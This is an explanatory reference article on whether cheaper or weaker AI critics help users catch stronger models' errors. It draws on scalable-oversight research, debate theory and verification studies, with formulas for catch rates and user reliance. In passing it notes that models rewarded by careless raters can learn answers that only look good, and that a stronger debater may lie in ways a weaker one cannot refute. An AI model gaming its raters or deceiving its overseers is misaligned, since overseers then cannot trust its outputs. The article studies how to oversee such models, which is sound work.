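# Cheaper AI models as critics of stronger models' answers: whether they help users catch errors

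## How the arrangement works and how to tell whether it helps

An AI critic is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that reads a question and another model's answer and comments on what is wrong with the answer. Developers have used critics for some years to train and test their models. More recently, critics have appeared in office and programming software, where they review work meant for ordinary users. Every review costs money, which is a reason to use a cheaper model than the one that wrote the answer. The user may then receive a strong model's answer along with comments from a model that understands the question less well.

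The arrangement has three parties. The *answerer* is the model that produces the answer. The *critic* comments on that answer. The *user* accepts or rejects it, and may know less about the subject than either model. Researchers call whoever makes the final decision the *judge*, and in some experiments another model takes this role instead of a person.

Suppose a tenant asks how many days there are from 20 February to 5 March 2028, and the answerer replies 13. A valid critique would be that 2028 is a leap year, so February has 29 days and the count is 14. Now suppose the answerer had correctly replied 14, and the critic had objected that February has 28 days, so the count should be 13. The false objection is as short and definite as the valid one, so the tenant can't tell from the wording which model is right. They can find out by looking up whether 2028 is a leap year, which is less work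 than checking a whole answer without knowing where to look.

The idea of using AI critics comes from *scalable oversight*, research on helping people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a rater who misses errors ends up rewarding answers that only look good. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) presented critics as a way to help such raters. In the experiments behind it, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the same model wrote both the answers and the critiques, so the critic was not weaker. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to get harder as AI systems become more capable than their overseers, so their Google DeepMind plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*,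 relies partly on AI to do the overseeing. AI critics are now also available to people who use AI in their own work. Programmers using Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a text terminal, can switch on a reviewer named Rubber Duck, which uses a model from a different AI family than the agent's. In a Microsoft research assistant, Claude reviews reports that GPT has drafted, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. Checking answers is part of a paid rater's job, but *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that some chatbot users always check answers and others never do.

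### Cheaper, smaller, weaker or just different

"A cheaper critic" can mean four things, and evidence about one often doesn't apply to the others.

A cheaper model is one that costs the user less to run, which depends on more than its list price. Providers list a price per token (a word or piece of a word), but reasoning models also produce long runs of hidden "thinking" tokens before they answer, and the customer pays for those too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight models on nine sets of tasks and found that the model with the lower list price cost more to run in 21.8% of 252 comparisons. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but cost 22% more over the nine sets together. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, reports that a revised version of the study put the share at roughly one in three of 336 comparisons.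 A model that costs less to run is also not necessarily less able. In Moon's own test on 30 competition mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra got 28 right at about 2 cents a call. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 attempted each problem five times and was right in 137 of 150 calls, at about 7 cents a call. Thirty problems are too few to rank the two models by ability, but Terra was plainly cheaper and there is no sign that it was weaker.

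*Smaller* refers to the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Every year, models need fewer parameters to reason and follow instructions equally well. On common tests, a model with 7 billion parameters from 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023. The number of parameters needed to store facts has not fallen in the same way, as Li (2026) showed in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* with a test of 1,400 factual questions of rising obscurity. Across 100 models with known release dates and sizes, Li found no sign that newer models answered more of these questions correctly than older ones of the same size. A small recent critic may therefore follow an argument as well as a large older model but be unable to tell whether an obscure date in it is right. Users usually cannot tell how small a critic is, because the leading companies do not publish parameter counts. Li's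 estimates for their models can be off by a factor of about three in either direction.

A *weaker* critic is one that does worse than the answerer on the task itself, usually because it is smaller and cheaper. Such a critic may still be a decent checker. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), yet a far stronger model agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts on critiques. The models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) solved 60–74% of problems alone and scored 76–91% when they only had to verify an answer. Luck explains some of that gap, since it is easier to guess a yes-or-no verdict correctly than to guess an answer.

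A critic can also differ from the model it reviews without being stronger, weaker or cheaper. Rubber Duck is an example. When GitHub (2026) revised it in May, sessions run by Claude got a stronger GPT reviewer than before. The hope is that a model from another developer will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) partly supports this, finding that models from the same developer or with the same architecture share more of their errors. But it also found that accurate models share more errors, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models improve. They also had models grade other models' answers, and the graders favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

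How much does a different family buy? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both would accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, and 5% of the time in the worst case. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint acceptance depended too heavily on the models'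 individual error rates for the lower correlation to help much. These models judged fixed claims separately, which is simpler than commenting on another model's answer, but the formula suggests a trade-off for weaker critics, whose mistakes may overlap less with a strong answerer's but are more frequent.

### Three rates for a critic

The *catch rate*, which statisticians call recall, is the share of wrong answers in which the critic names a real error. Objecting to a wrong answer for a bad reason doesn't count. For example, a critic that objected to the tenant's 13 because it thought both end dates should count would arrive at 14 by a bad argument. The *false objection rate* is the share of right answers that the critic objects to. Neither rate means much without the other. A critic that never objects has a false objection rate of zero but catches no errors, and one that objects to everything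 has a false objection rate of 100%.

*Precision* is the share of the critic's objections that are valid. It matters most to the user, who sees an objection without knowing whether the answer is right. Precision also depends on something outside the critic, namely how many of the answers are wrong to begin with. If the critic raises at most one objection per answer, then

precision = e·r / (e·r + (1−e)·f)

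where e is the answerer's error rate, r the catch rate and f the false objection rate. As e falls, valid objections run out while false ones become slightly more common. Doctors know this as the base-rate effect, from screening for rare diseases, where a good test can still produce mostly false alarms.

### Counting right verdicts

A critic can do well on all of these rates and leave the user no better off, because the user may ignore valid objections or believe false ones. The formula below, which is this reference's own arithmetic, adds the user. It gives the change in the share of right verdicts, where a right verdict means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one:

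change = e·r·g + (1−e)(1−f)·t − (1−e)·f·h − e·(1−r)·s

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| e | the answerer's error rate |
| r | the critic's catch rate |
| f | the critic's false objection rate |
| g | the added chance that a valid critique makes the user reject a wrong answer |
| h | the added chance that a false objection makes the user reject a right answer |
| s | the fall in the user's own error-catching when the critic finds nothing |
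| t | the fall in wrongful rejections when the critic approves |

Without the critic, the user would reject a share b of the wrong answers. The critic identifies a real error in a share r of them, and there the user's rejection rate rises to b + g. In the rest, the critic finds nothing and the user relaxes, so the rate drops to b − s. The average rejection rate for wrong answers is therefore b + r·g − (1−r)·s. Subtracting b gives the change due to the critic, and multiplying that by e gives the first and last terms of the formula. The same calculation for right answers gives the two middle terms.

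Although b drops out of the formula, it still limits s, which cannot be larger than b. A novice who never spots an error alone has no vigilance to lose when the critic finds nothing, but an expert does. For simplicity, the formula treats a wrong answer that draws only a bad objection as if the critic had found nothing.

Human-factors research, which studies how pilots and other operators work with machines, has long distinguished two habits that correspond to these terms. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) calls acting on an alarm *compliance* and taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well *reliance*. Here, g and h measure compliance with the critic, and s and t measure reliance on its silence. Both habits can lead to errors at once. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, software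 marked suspicious areas on medical images. Participants missed far fewer tumours when the mark was in the right place, but they depended on the marks too much, and a wrong mark led to more false alarms than no mark. The effects may differ in size for written critiques, because a critic's comment gives reasons and a mark on an image does not.

### The same critic with two answerers

In this example, a critic with a catch rate of 60% and a false objection rate of 10% reviews 1,000 answers. The other values are g = 50%, h = 10%, s = 25% and t = 0. All of these values are invented. The table varies only the answerer's error rate and, in the last column, the user's willingness to believe a false objection.

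| Per 1,000 answers | 30% wrong | 5% wrong | 5% wrong, h = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| Valid objections | 180 | 30 | 30 |
| False objections | 70 | 95 | 95 |
| Precision | 72% | 24% | 24% |
| Wrong answers rejected thanks to a valid objection | +90 | +15 | +15 |
| Right answers rejected because of a false objection | −7 | −9.5 | −19 |
| Wrong answers accepted because the critic found nothing | −30 | −5 | −5 |
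| **Change in right verdicts** | **+53** | **+0.5** | **−9** |

With the error-prone answerer, the critic adds 53 right verdicts. With the better one, it adds about half a verdict, and the user has to read 125 objections, 95 of them false. If users are twice as ready to believe a false objection, the critic leaves them with fewer right verdicts than they would reach without it. The critic is the same in both columns and becomes less useful because the answerer has improved. With these values, it stops adding right verdicts overall once fewer than about 4.8% of answers are wrong, or about 9% if h is 20%.

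An error rate of 5% is plausible. Claude Sonnet 5 was wrong in about 9% of its calls on Moon's competition problems, and Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, got all 30 right with one attempt at each. The relevant rate is the one on the user's own questions, which may be much easier or harder.

The table probably overstates the critic's benefit by keeping the catch rate at 60% throughout. When an answerer improves, the errors that disappear are likely to be the ones that were easy to catch, and Saunders and colleagues found that flaws in larger models' answers were harder to critique. If the catch rate drops to 40% at an error rate of 5%, the gain of half a verdict becomes a loss of 7 verdicts.

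Setting t to zero has the opposite effect, because it leaves out users who reject right answers from general distrust and whom a critic's approval could reassure. Nearly all of a good answerer's answers are right, so even a small effect adds up. With t at 2%, the gain in the middle column grows from half a verdict to about 18. The critic still helps less with the better answerer as long as t is below about 23%. But a critic can reassure users without any skill at finding errors. With the same s and t, one that approved every answer without reading it would add 6 or 7 right verdicts per 1,000 at an error rate of 5%. The total number of right verdicts is therefore not enough to distinguish such a critic from one that finds errors, and experiments need to report results for wrong and right answers separately.

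Users may also adapt to false alarms. Drnec and colleagues report that frequent false alarms make people slower to act on alarms, because they spend time and attention verifying each one. Someone who has learned that three objections in four are false may start to discount them all. If g and h both halve in the middle column, the user reaches about 2 fewer right verdicts with the critic than without it, because the user ignores more of the valid objections but still relaxes when the critic is silent.

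Finally, the formula gives every verdict equal weight, but users often should not. In the last column, the critic leads users to reject 10 more wrong answers, after subtracting the errors they miss because the critic didn't flag them, and 19 more right ones. The critic is therefore worth using if accepting a wrong answer does at least 1.9 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is very likely true for a question about a drug dose but not for a pub quiz.

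## Three views on weaker critics

Researchers disagree about whether a weaker critic helps. Supporters argue that finding fault with an answer takes less skill than producing one, and that users can check a specific objection more easily than a whole answer. Skeptics reply that a weaker model misses the errors a stronger one makes and objects to things it doesn't understand. A third group worries more about users, who tend to believe a fluent model. This group would rather have the second model supply evidence than opinions. Most of these arguments come from research on training AI systems, on models that grade other models, and on how people use machines, so they apply only partly to a cheap model that reviews a better one's answers for an ordinary user.

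### Checking is easier than producing

The case for critics goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems. Two systems argue over a question in front of a human judge, who picks the one that made the most useful true statements. In one example, a traveler asks where to go on vacation. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second could reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveler can't realistically compare every destination in the world, but they can check both claims about the passport. The method depends on it being "harder to lie than to refute a lie" in a debate, which Irving and colleagues call an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

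They also gave a mathematical argument for why objections help a judge of limited ability. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computation they require, distinguishes problems that a fast procedure can solve (the class P) from problems whose solutions a fast procedure can check (NP). Sudoku illustrates the difference, since filling in a large grid is hard and checking a full one is easy. Let the judge H be a fast procedure. If a model proposes an answer x to a question q, the judge can handle any problem that comes down to whether some x passes the check. A critic adds a step:

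∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

In words, there is an answer x that the judge still accepts after hearing any objection y. Problems of this form are probably harder than those in NP, and each further round of replies extends the range of problems the judge can settle. With enough rounds, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in board games of limited length. This result assumes perfect players, however. The ∀ covers every possible objection, but a real critic raises only those it can find, and a weak critic will find fewer.

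Saunders and colleagues reduced the exchange to a single round of criticism. They reasoned that recognizing an error is easier than avoiding it, and that confirming an error someone else found is easier still. A programmer, for example, can usually confirm a bug faster than find one. They were less sure that a model that can write a good answer can also explain what is wrong with a bad one. Criticizing a poor plot is easier than writing a good story, but someone who can smile for a camera may struggle to say why another person's smile looks fake.

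Jan Leike, one of Saunders's co-authors, argued more broadly in the essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that judging work is easier than doing it. Leike's examples include sports fans, who can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers, who can compare phones they could never build. Leike also cites NeurIPS, a large AI conference, where a paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. The conference rejects most papers, so two committees deciding at random would also agree fairly often, which makes the 77% less impressive. The reviewers are also researchers, so the example is better evidence that checking is quick than that a less able person can do it.

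One of the puzzles in the experiments by Saunders and colleagues shows how a critic could find a flaw in an answer that it could not have produced. The answerer has to set nine variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Finding a combination that works can take a lot of trial and error, because changing a variable to satisfy one condition may break another. The critic only has to go down the list until it reaches a condition that fails, and the user can confirm the failure by looking up that condition's three variables.

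Long answers can give a critic a similar advantage. Suppose an answer takes 20 steps and a weak model gets each step right 95% of the time, so it would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. If a stronger model makes a mistake on one step, and the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the weak model still has a 95% chance of getting that step right and so of noticing the mistake. The weak model may also know things that the stronger one does not. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones and found that the strong models gained more when the two models differed more. They attribute this to complementary knowledge.

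Supporters can also tolerate some false objections. Saunders and colleagues say that critiques do not always have to be valid to be useful, although too many bad ones would waste people's time. If users check what they read, a false objection takes a minute or two to check, while a valid one may prevent a serious mistake.

The argument from debate, however, supports weak judges better than it supports weak critics. Irving and colleagues assume that the debaters are "approximately matched in strength", because a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways that the other cannot refute. In one of their examples, a debater called Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some large number. If the total is wrong, Alice must also be wrong about either the lower or the upper half of the range. The opponent, Bob, points out which half, and they keep dividing the range this way until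 they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge needs only simple arithmetic and one test for primality, but Bob has to count primes about as well as Alice does to know which half is wrong each time.

Later theory narrows the gap. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. But these debates are structured exchanges, while a chatbot user gets one comment on a finished answer. Supporters may do better to reply that an ordinary answering model is not trying to deceive anyone, so the critic only has to find honest mistakes. That makes the critic's job easier, though perhaps less than it seems, because training on careless ratings can reward answers that only look good.

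### Shared blind spots and false objections

Skeptics point out that many answers, unlike a completed sudoku, don't contain what a reader needs to check them. One example is a sentence that gives the year of a treaty. A critic with the wrong year, or with no information about the treaty, can't find an error in the date by reading more carefully. This matters particularly for small models, which recall fewer obscure facts, as Li's test showed.

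Some of the best examples of work that can be harder to check than to produce come from supporters. Leike notes that buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell without a laboratory whether a pill contains what the label promises. It is also easier to sign your name than to judge whether a signature is genuine. And if a programmer can't run some code because it might be malicious, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the hidden flaw. Saunders and colleagues list among their limitations that "Evaluation is not always easier than generation". For instance, assessing a plan for dealing with climate change may require answering complex economic questions, which in turn depend on predictions about climate change.

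Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, tested how models' ability to judge answers relates to their ability to answer math, programming and general questions. Only the larger models judged answers noticeably better than random guessing, and models did worse at judging answers to questions they were unsure about themselves. Models have improved so much since 2023 that a critic can certainly be smaller now. There is more reason to think the finding about uncertainty still holds, because a strong model's remaining mistakes are likely to be on questions that a weaker critic also finds difficult.

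A more basic problem is that a weaker critic will raise more false objections than valid ones if it checks answers by working out its own and comparing the two. Suppose the answerer is right on 900 of 1,000 questions and the critic on 750. If their mistakes are unrelated, the critic will be right on about 75 of the questions the answerer gets wrong and wrong on about 225 of those it gets right, which produces 75 valid objections and 225 false ones. If they tend to miss the same questions, the critic might be right on only about 20 of the answerer's 100 errors. It must then be right on 730 of the other 900 questions, which leaves 170 false objections. False objections outnumber valid ones by 150 in both cases because the gap always equals the difference between the two models' scores. Questions that both models get right count equally toward both scores, so the whole difference comes from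 questions that only one of them gets right.

This holds for any weaker critic and any set of questions, as long as the critic only answers the question again and objects when the answers differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows the same effect with real models. When one model's answers were used as the key to mark other models, models more accurate than the marker scored too low, because their right answers counted as wrong wherever the marker had erred. Less accurate models scored too high, because mistakes they shared with the marker counted as right.

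The 20-step example has the same weakness. A critic that redoes every step with 95% accuracy and objects to each mismatch would find fault with 64% of fully correct answers. Weaker critics can avoid this only by checking the answer in some way other than redoing it, such as going through a list of conditions, or by staying silent when they are unsure. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how often real questions can be checked without redoing the answer, and whether models check them that way when they can.

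A critic that can tell good answers from bad ones may still be unable to name the flaw. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at ranking summaries by quality than at explaining what was wrong with the poor ones, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. A user told only that an answer is probably bad doesn't know which part to check.

There is strong evidence that models share blind spots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that 37 models all got the same 160 questions wrong on a test of more than 12,000. On some of these, all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine. The answer key may be wrong for a few of the 160, which would make the models look worse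 than they are. But a critic from this group would have been no help on the questions they all truly got wrong.

More recent models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right. Skeptics can point out that nobody could have told from the answers alone which model to believe, and the study concludes that greater reliability has to come from better models or from grounding, which means tying answers to source documents. Supporters can reply that a critic, unlike a vote, gives a reason. If a model that was right had cited the relevant article of the law, a user could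 have looked it up.

These are all multiple-choice tests, where a plausible wrong option leads many models to the same mistake. Free-form answers can differ in more ways, but they also contain more that a critic might misread. Multiple-choice tests therefore probably understate how often critics raise valid objections and false ones.

### Evidence instead of verdicts

Both arguments are about what the critic can do, but the case for it also depends on users reading an objection and then checking it. Shah and colleagues doubt that people can be relied on to do this. If an AI assistant has "spoon-fed" a rater the answer along with a persuasive explanation, the rater may always defer to it, and then there is little point in involving a person. Chatbot users could do the same, since checking takes time and someone who knows less than either model has a good reason to defer to one of them. Saunders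 and colleagues also concede that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

Shah and colleagues describe several habits that would make this worse. Raters who are tired or find the material difficult may assume that longer is better. People also tend to agree with what they are told and to favor answers that match their own beliefs. Irving and colleagues had raised a related worry about debate, that people judge an argument more by whether they already believe its conclusion than by its logic. A long false objection that fits the user's hunch could then be more persuasive than a short valid one that does not.

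Deferring to a weak critic can be worse than having no critic. In the earlier example, 5% of answers are wrong and the critic raises 30 valid and 95 false objections per 1,000 answers. A user who accepted every answer would be right 950 times. A user who rejected every answer the critic objected to would be right only 885 times, because they would throw out more than three correct answers for each wrong one.

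Human-factors researchers distinguish machines that gather information from machines that make decisions. The collision-avoidance system in an airliner does both. It displays nearby aircraft and, in an emergency, issues an instruction to climb or descend. An instruction makes sense there because the pilots have only seconds to act and the system is very reliable. A user reading an answer usually has more time, and a weak critic is much less reliable. Both differences favor giving the user information rather than an instruction.

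The tenant who asked about February 2028 would then get a calendar page for that month instead of a comment that the answer is wrong. The page shows 29 days, and the tenant can do the rest of the count. The tenant would have no opinion to defer to, and a correct calendar would not support the false objection that the month has 28 days. A cheap model might do this well, because finding the page takes less knowledge than judging the answer. In the Colombian case, a model that did not know the law could still retrieve the article that settles the question.

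*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that tested different kinds of assistance for people checking facts, describes the problem as one of human-computer interaction. On that view, the main task is to find help that gets people to reason better. A more accurate critic would not be enough if people stopped thinking when they read its comments.

This position is closer to debate than it may appear. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people see a photo of a cat or a dog and argue over which it is, in front of a judge who can't see it. The debaters can say anything, but each may also reveal one pixel, which they cannot fake. One might say that the center of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, while the other insists that it is a blade of grass. They narrow the dispute to the color of a single point, which one of them then reveals. In informal play, the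 honest side usually won. The arguments were useful because they led the judge to evidence the judge could accept without trusting either debater.

Evidence can still mislead, depending on which parts of it are shown. Irving and colleagues also ran a version with handwritten digits, in which two programs took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier, one to support the correct digit and the other to support a wrong one. Every pixel was genuine, but after six pixels the program supporting the wrong digit still won on about 11% of the images. It was especially easy to pass off a 4 as a 9 or a 5 as an 8. A weak model that gathers sources for a user may mislead by accident, by picking a one-sided set or a passage about the wrong year.

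For some errors, the critic also has nothing to quote. A flawed step in a new proof doesn't contradict any document, and Shah and colleagues point out that some good judgments come from patterns in large amounts of data that no one can put into words. Beginners may also not see what a passage implies. The tenant might not notice that the calendar page was relevant if it was shown without comment. A plain statement that the count was off by a day would have been enough. Withholding the critic's opinion protects users from its mistakes, but they also lose its help when it is right.

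### What would settle the disagreement

The three views disagree mostly about things that experiments can measure, and each disputed quantity is a term in the formula for the change in correct verdicts.

The catch rate, r, divides supporters and skeptics most directly. The most informative test would use only questions that the critic gets wrong when it answers them alone. If critics still name the real errors in a stronger model's answers to those questions, skeptics would have to give up the claim that a critic cannot see past its own knowledge. If the catch rate drops to almost nothing, supporters would have to accept that critics help only where they could have answered the question themselves. The catch rate also has to reach a minimum, because users relax when the critic is silent. Critics make users reject more wrong answers overall only if

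r > s / (g + s)

where g reflects how readily users act on valid critiques and s how much they relax. With the earlier values of 50% for g and 25% for s, the minimum is one third. A critic below that would lead users to accept more wrong answers than they would without it, even if it never raised a false objection.

Skeptics also predict a high false objection rate, f, on right answers that the critic could not have produced. Valid objections outnumber false ones only if f is below e·r/(1−e), where e is the share of answers that are wrong and r is the share of those wrong answers that the critic catches. If 5% of answers are wrong and the critic catches 60% of them, it can object to no more than about 3% of right answers. If weaker critics met this standard on hard questions, skeptics would be wrong to say that they mostly add noise. If they objected to a fifth of right answers, supporters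 could defend them only by relying on users to sort good objections from bad.

Comparing g and h, users' responses to valid and false objections, would show whether they can do that. If specific objections are easy to check, g should be much larger than h, even for people who know little about the subject. If g and h were roughly equal, users would be following the critic without checking it, and supporters would have to drop one of their main arguments. A large gap would weaken the case for withholding verdicts, since it would show that users can handle a critic's opinion. Those who want to withhold verdicts would have to give up their position if showing evidence alone reduced g as much as h, because users would just be paying less attention to the critic.

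The last quantity, s, is the effect of the critic's silence on how hard users search for errors. "No errors found" is also a verdict, and a weak critic will often give it about a wrong answer. Skeptics would have to grant that a missed error does no extra harm if users search just as hard after reading this message. If users search much less, supporters would have to count that loss against the errors the critic catches. Showing evidence instead of a verdict might not solve this problem, because a row of sources under an answer can also make it look as if someone has checked it, and users may relax as much as they would after the critic's approval.

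## Can a weaker model find a stronger model's errors?

In an early OpenAI experiment, Saunders and colleagues trained five models of increasing size and ability both to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. They then had each model criticize summaries by all five, which tested weaker critics on stronger models' work, and people judged whether each critique was valid and helpful. In one example, a summary of a story's setting described a medieval kingdom but left out that the kingdom is in a video game. Critics were supposed to find flaws like this omission.

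Smaller critics tended to write fewer helpful critiques of the same model's summaries, and the same critic tended to write fewer helpful critiques when a larger model had written the summaries. Both patterns put a weaker critic at a disadvantage. Larger models were better at criticizing their own summaries, so a critic that improves along with the answerer can keep writing helpful critiques. A cheap critic that stays the same while the answerer improves will probably write fewer of them.

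Saunders and colleagues counted only summaries in which people had found a flaw themselves, so this result doesn't cover the errors that people overlook, where a critic would be most useful. People found flaws in most of the summaries, even those from the best models, while a good model today may be wrong on only a few percent of a user's questions. The critics also had to write a critique of every summary, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have objected to a good one if given the choice.

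The team also tried four tasks in which a program could check each critique exactly. These were adding six-digit numbers, alphabetizing words, answering multiple-choice questions about a text, and the true-or-false puzzles described earlier. Larger models usually criticized their own answers better on these tasks too, but the trend was less consistent. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to believe that critiques must keep improving as models grow.

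### Recognizing a bad answer and naming the flaw

A critic also has to put into words what is wrong. To find out how often models fail at this, Saunders and colleagues compared three scores, each of which measures the quality of a model's answers:

- **G (generator):** the average quality of the model's answers.
- **D (discriminator):** the quality after the model writes two answers, estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw, and keeps the better-looking one.
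- **C (critique):** the quality after the model writes two answers and a critique of each, people judge which critiques are valid and how serious they are, and the answer with the less serious flaw is kept.

If D is higher than C, the model can recognize some bad answers without being able to say what is wrong with them.

D was higher than C for summaries, where larger models did not close the gap, and for the true-or-false puzzles. C was higher for addition and the reading questions. Saunders and colleagues note that critiques have an advantage in this comparison because someone checks them. In the addition task, a critic identifies a digit as wrong and proposes a replacement. If it is only guessing, the checker discards the bad guesses and keeps the good ones. A user who checks every objection would give a weak critic the same advantage, at least where checking is as easy as adding up one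 column of digits.

Part of the gap on summaries may also be unrelated to flaws the model detected. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognize a particular writer's style and predict that this person's summaries tend to be poor. Its estimate would then be right more often, but without identifying a specific flaw for the user.

### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

Those models are now more than four years old. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger test with 14 open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model answered about 4,400 questions in math, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and checked answers from all 15 models, including itself. The checkers wrote out their reasoning and ended with a verdict of correct or incorrect. Every question had a known answer, so the scores did not depend on people noticing the errors. However,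 only the verdict was scored, so a checker that rejected a wrong answer for a bad reason still got credit. The rejection rates are therefore best read as upper limits on the catch rate.

The strength of the answerer made a large difference. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong math answers from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the gap was not caused by the stronger model's mistakes coming from harder problems. Qwen2.5-72B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, but it is a weaker critic in the sense used here because it solved only about 40% of one group of hard math problems, compared with about 60% for Qwen3-32B.

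In all three subjects, nearly all the checkers showed the same decline. The decline also appeared when the checker reasoned at length before deciding, when the checker had 235 billion parameters, and when Zhou and colleagues changed the instructions, for example by telling the checker to go through the solution step by step.

A rate of 17% is about half of what the critic in the earlier example needed, which was at least one third. If valid critiques still raised the user's chance of rejecting a wrong answer by 50 percentage points, and silence lowered that chance by more than about 10 points, the user would accept more wrong answers than without the critic.

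The checkers accepted nearly all of the strongest models' right answers, but also most of their wrong ones. Suppose an answerer is right 90% of the time and a checker accepts 95% of its right answers. If the checker rejects 68% of the wrong answers, an answer it accepts has a 96% chance of being right. If it rejects only 17%, the chance is 91%, barely higher than the 90% without a checker.

The drop from 68% to 17% may overstate the problem for two reasons. First, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, and related models are more likely to miss the same errors. Second, some answer keys may be wrong. When a key is wrong, a strong model's correct answer counts as an error, and a checker that accepts it appears to have missed one. This happens less often with weak models because they are less likely to have the right answer. Neither reason is likely to explain a decline that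 appeared with nearly every checker, but the true catch rate for this pair could be higher than the 17% verdict rate suggests.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models contradict themselves, make arithmetic errors, or stop before giving a final answer. A strong model's wrong solution is more often consistent throughout. It may overlook a case early on, then reason correctly from that oversight. To test this, they had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, look for superficial errors in 98,782 wrong answers. It found them in fewer of the wrong answers from more capable models.

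The tenant's question about February 2028 shows the difference. An answerer could wrongly get 13 days by writing "9 + 5 = 13", which any reader who checks the sum would catch. It could also write "8 + 5 = 13", which is correct arithmetic but assumes that February has 28 days, when in 2028 it has 29. A critic that only checks whether each line follows from the one before would approve the second answer. To catch the error, it has to question the assumed length of February.

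### Checkers that work out their own answer

In the examples that Zhou and colleagues examined, checkers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, as skeptics fear. On harder problems, their own solutions were more often wrong, and they rejected more correct answers. Among GPT-4o's wrongful rejections on hard problems, 39.1% contained a mistake in its own solution. The rest had other causes or contained mistakes that the analysis missed, so re-solving the problem explains many of the wrongful rejections but perhaps not most.

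This habit can make a checker worse than a coin toss. If a question has three options and the checker always picks a wrong one, it rejects every right answer, because its own choice never matches. When the answerer is wrong too, the checker picks the same wrong option about half the time and accepts it. The checker therefore judges none of the right answers correctly and about half of the wrong ones, while a coin toss would judge half of each correctly. Zhou and colleagues found scores below chance on their hardest reasoning questions and attribute them to this effect. The effect disappeared on open-ended math problems, where two models are much less likely to arrive at the same wrong answer by luck.

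A problem's difficulty had no clear effect on how many wrong answers most checkers rejected. This is plausible because the answers came from models of all strengths, and a weak model can make an obvious mistake on a hard problem as well as on an easy one. The two checkers that reasoned at length, however, caught more errors on easier problems.

Models that solved more problems were generally better checkers, which supports the skeptics' view, but the relationship depended on difficulty. It was roughly linear on problems of medium difficulty. On hard math problems, checking accuracy leveled off at roughly 65%, with right and wrong answers weighted equally so that guessing would score 50%. In the group of hard problems mentioned earlier, Qwen3-32B solved 50% more problems than Qwen2.5-72B but was hardly any better at checking them. On very easy problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved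 nearly everything, but their checking accuracy differed by about 10 points. A model can produce the right answer itself and still miss the error in another solution, or accept that solution because it sounds convincing.

The 65% score on hard math is some evidence that weaker models can find stronger models' errors, since the checkers did better than chance on problems they often could not solve. But it far from settles the question, because it averages over all 15 answerers, including weak ones with obvious mistakes, and over problems that a given checker could sometimes solve. It also does not measure whether the checkers could name the error.

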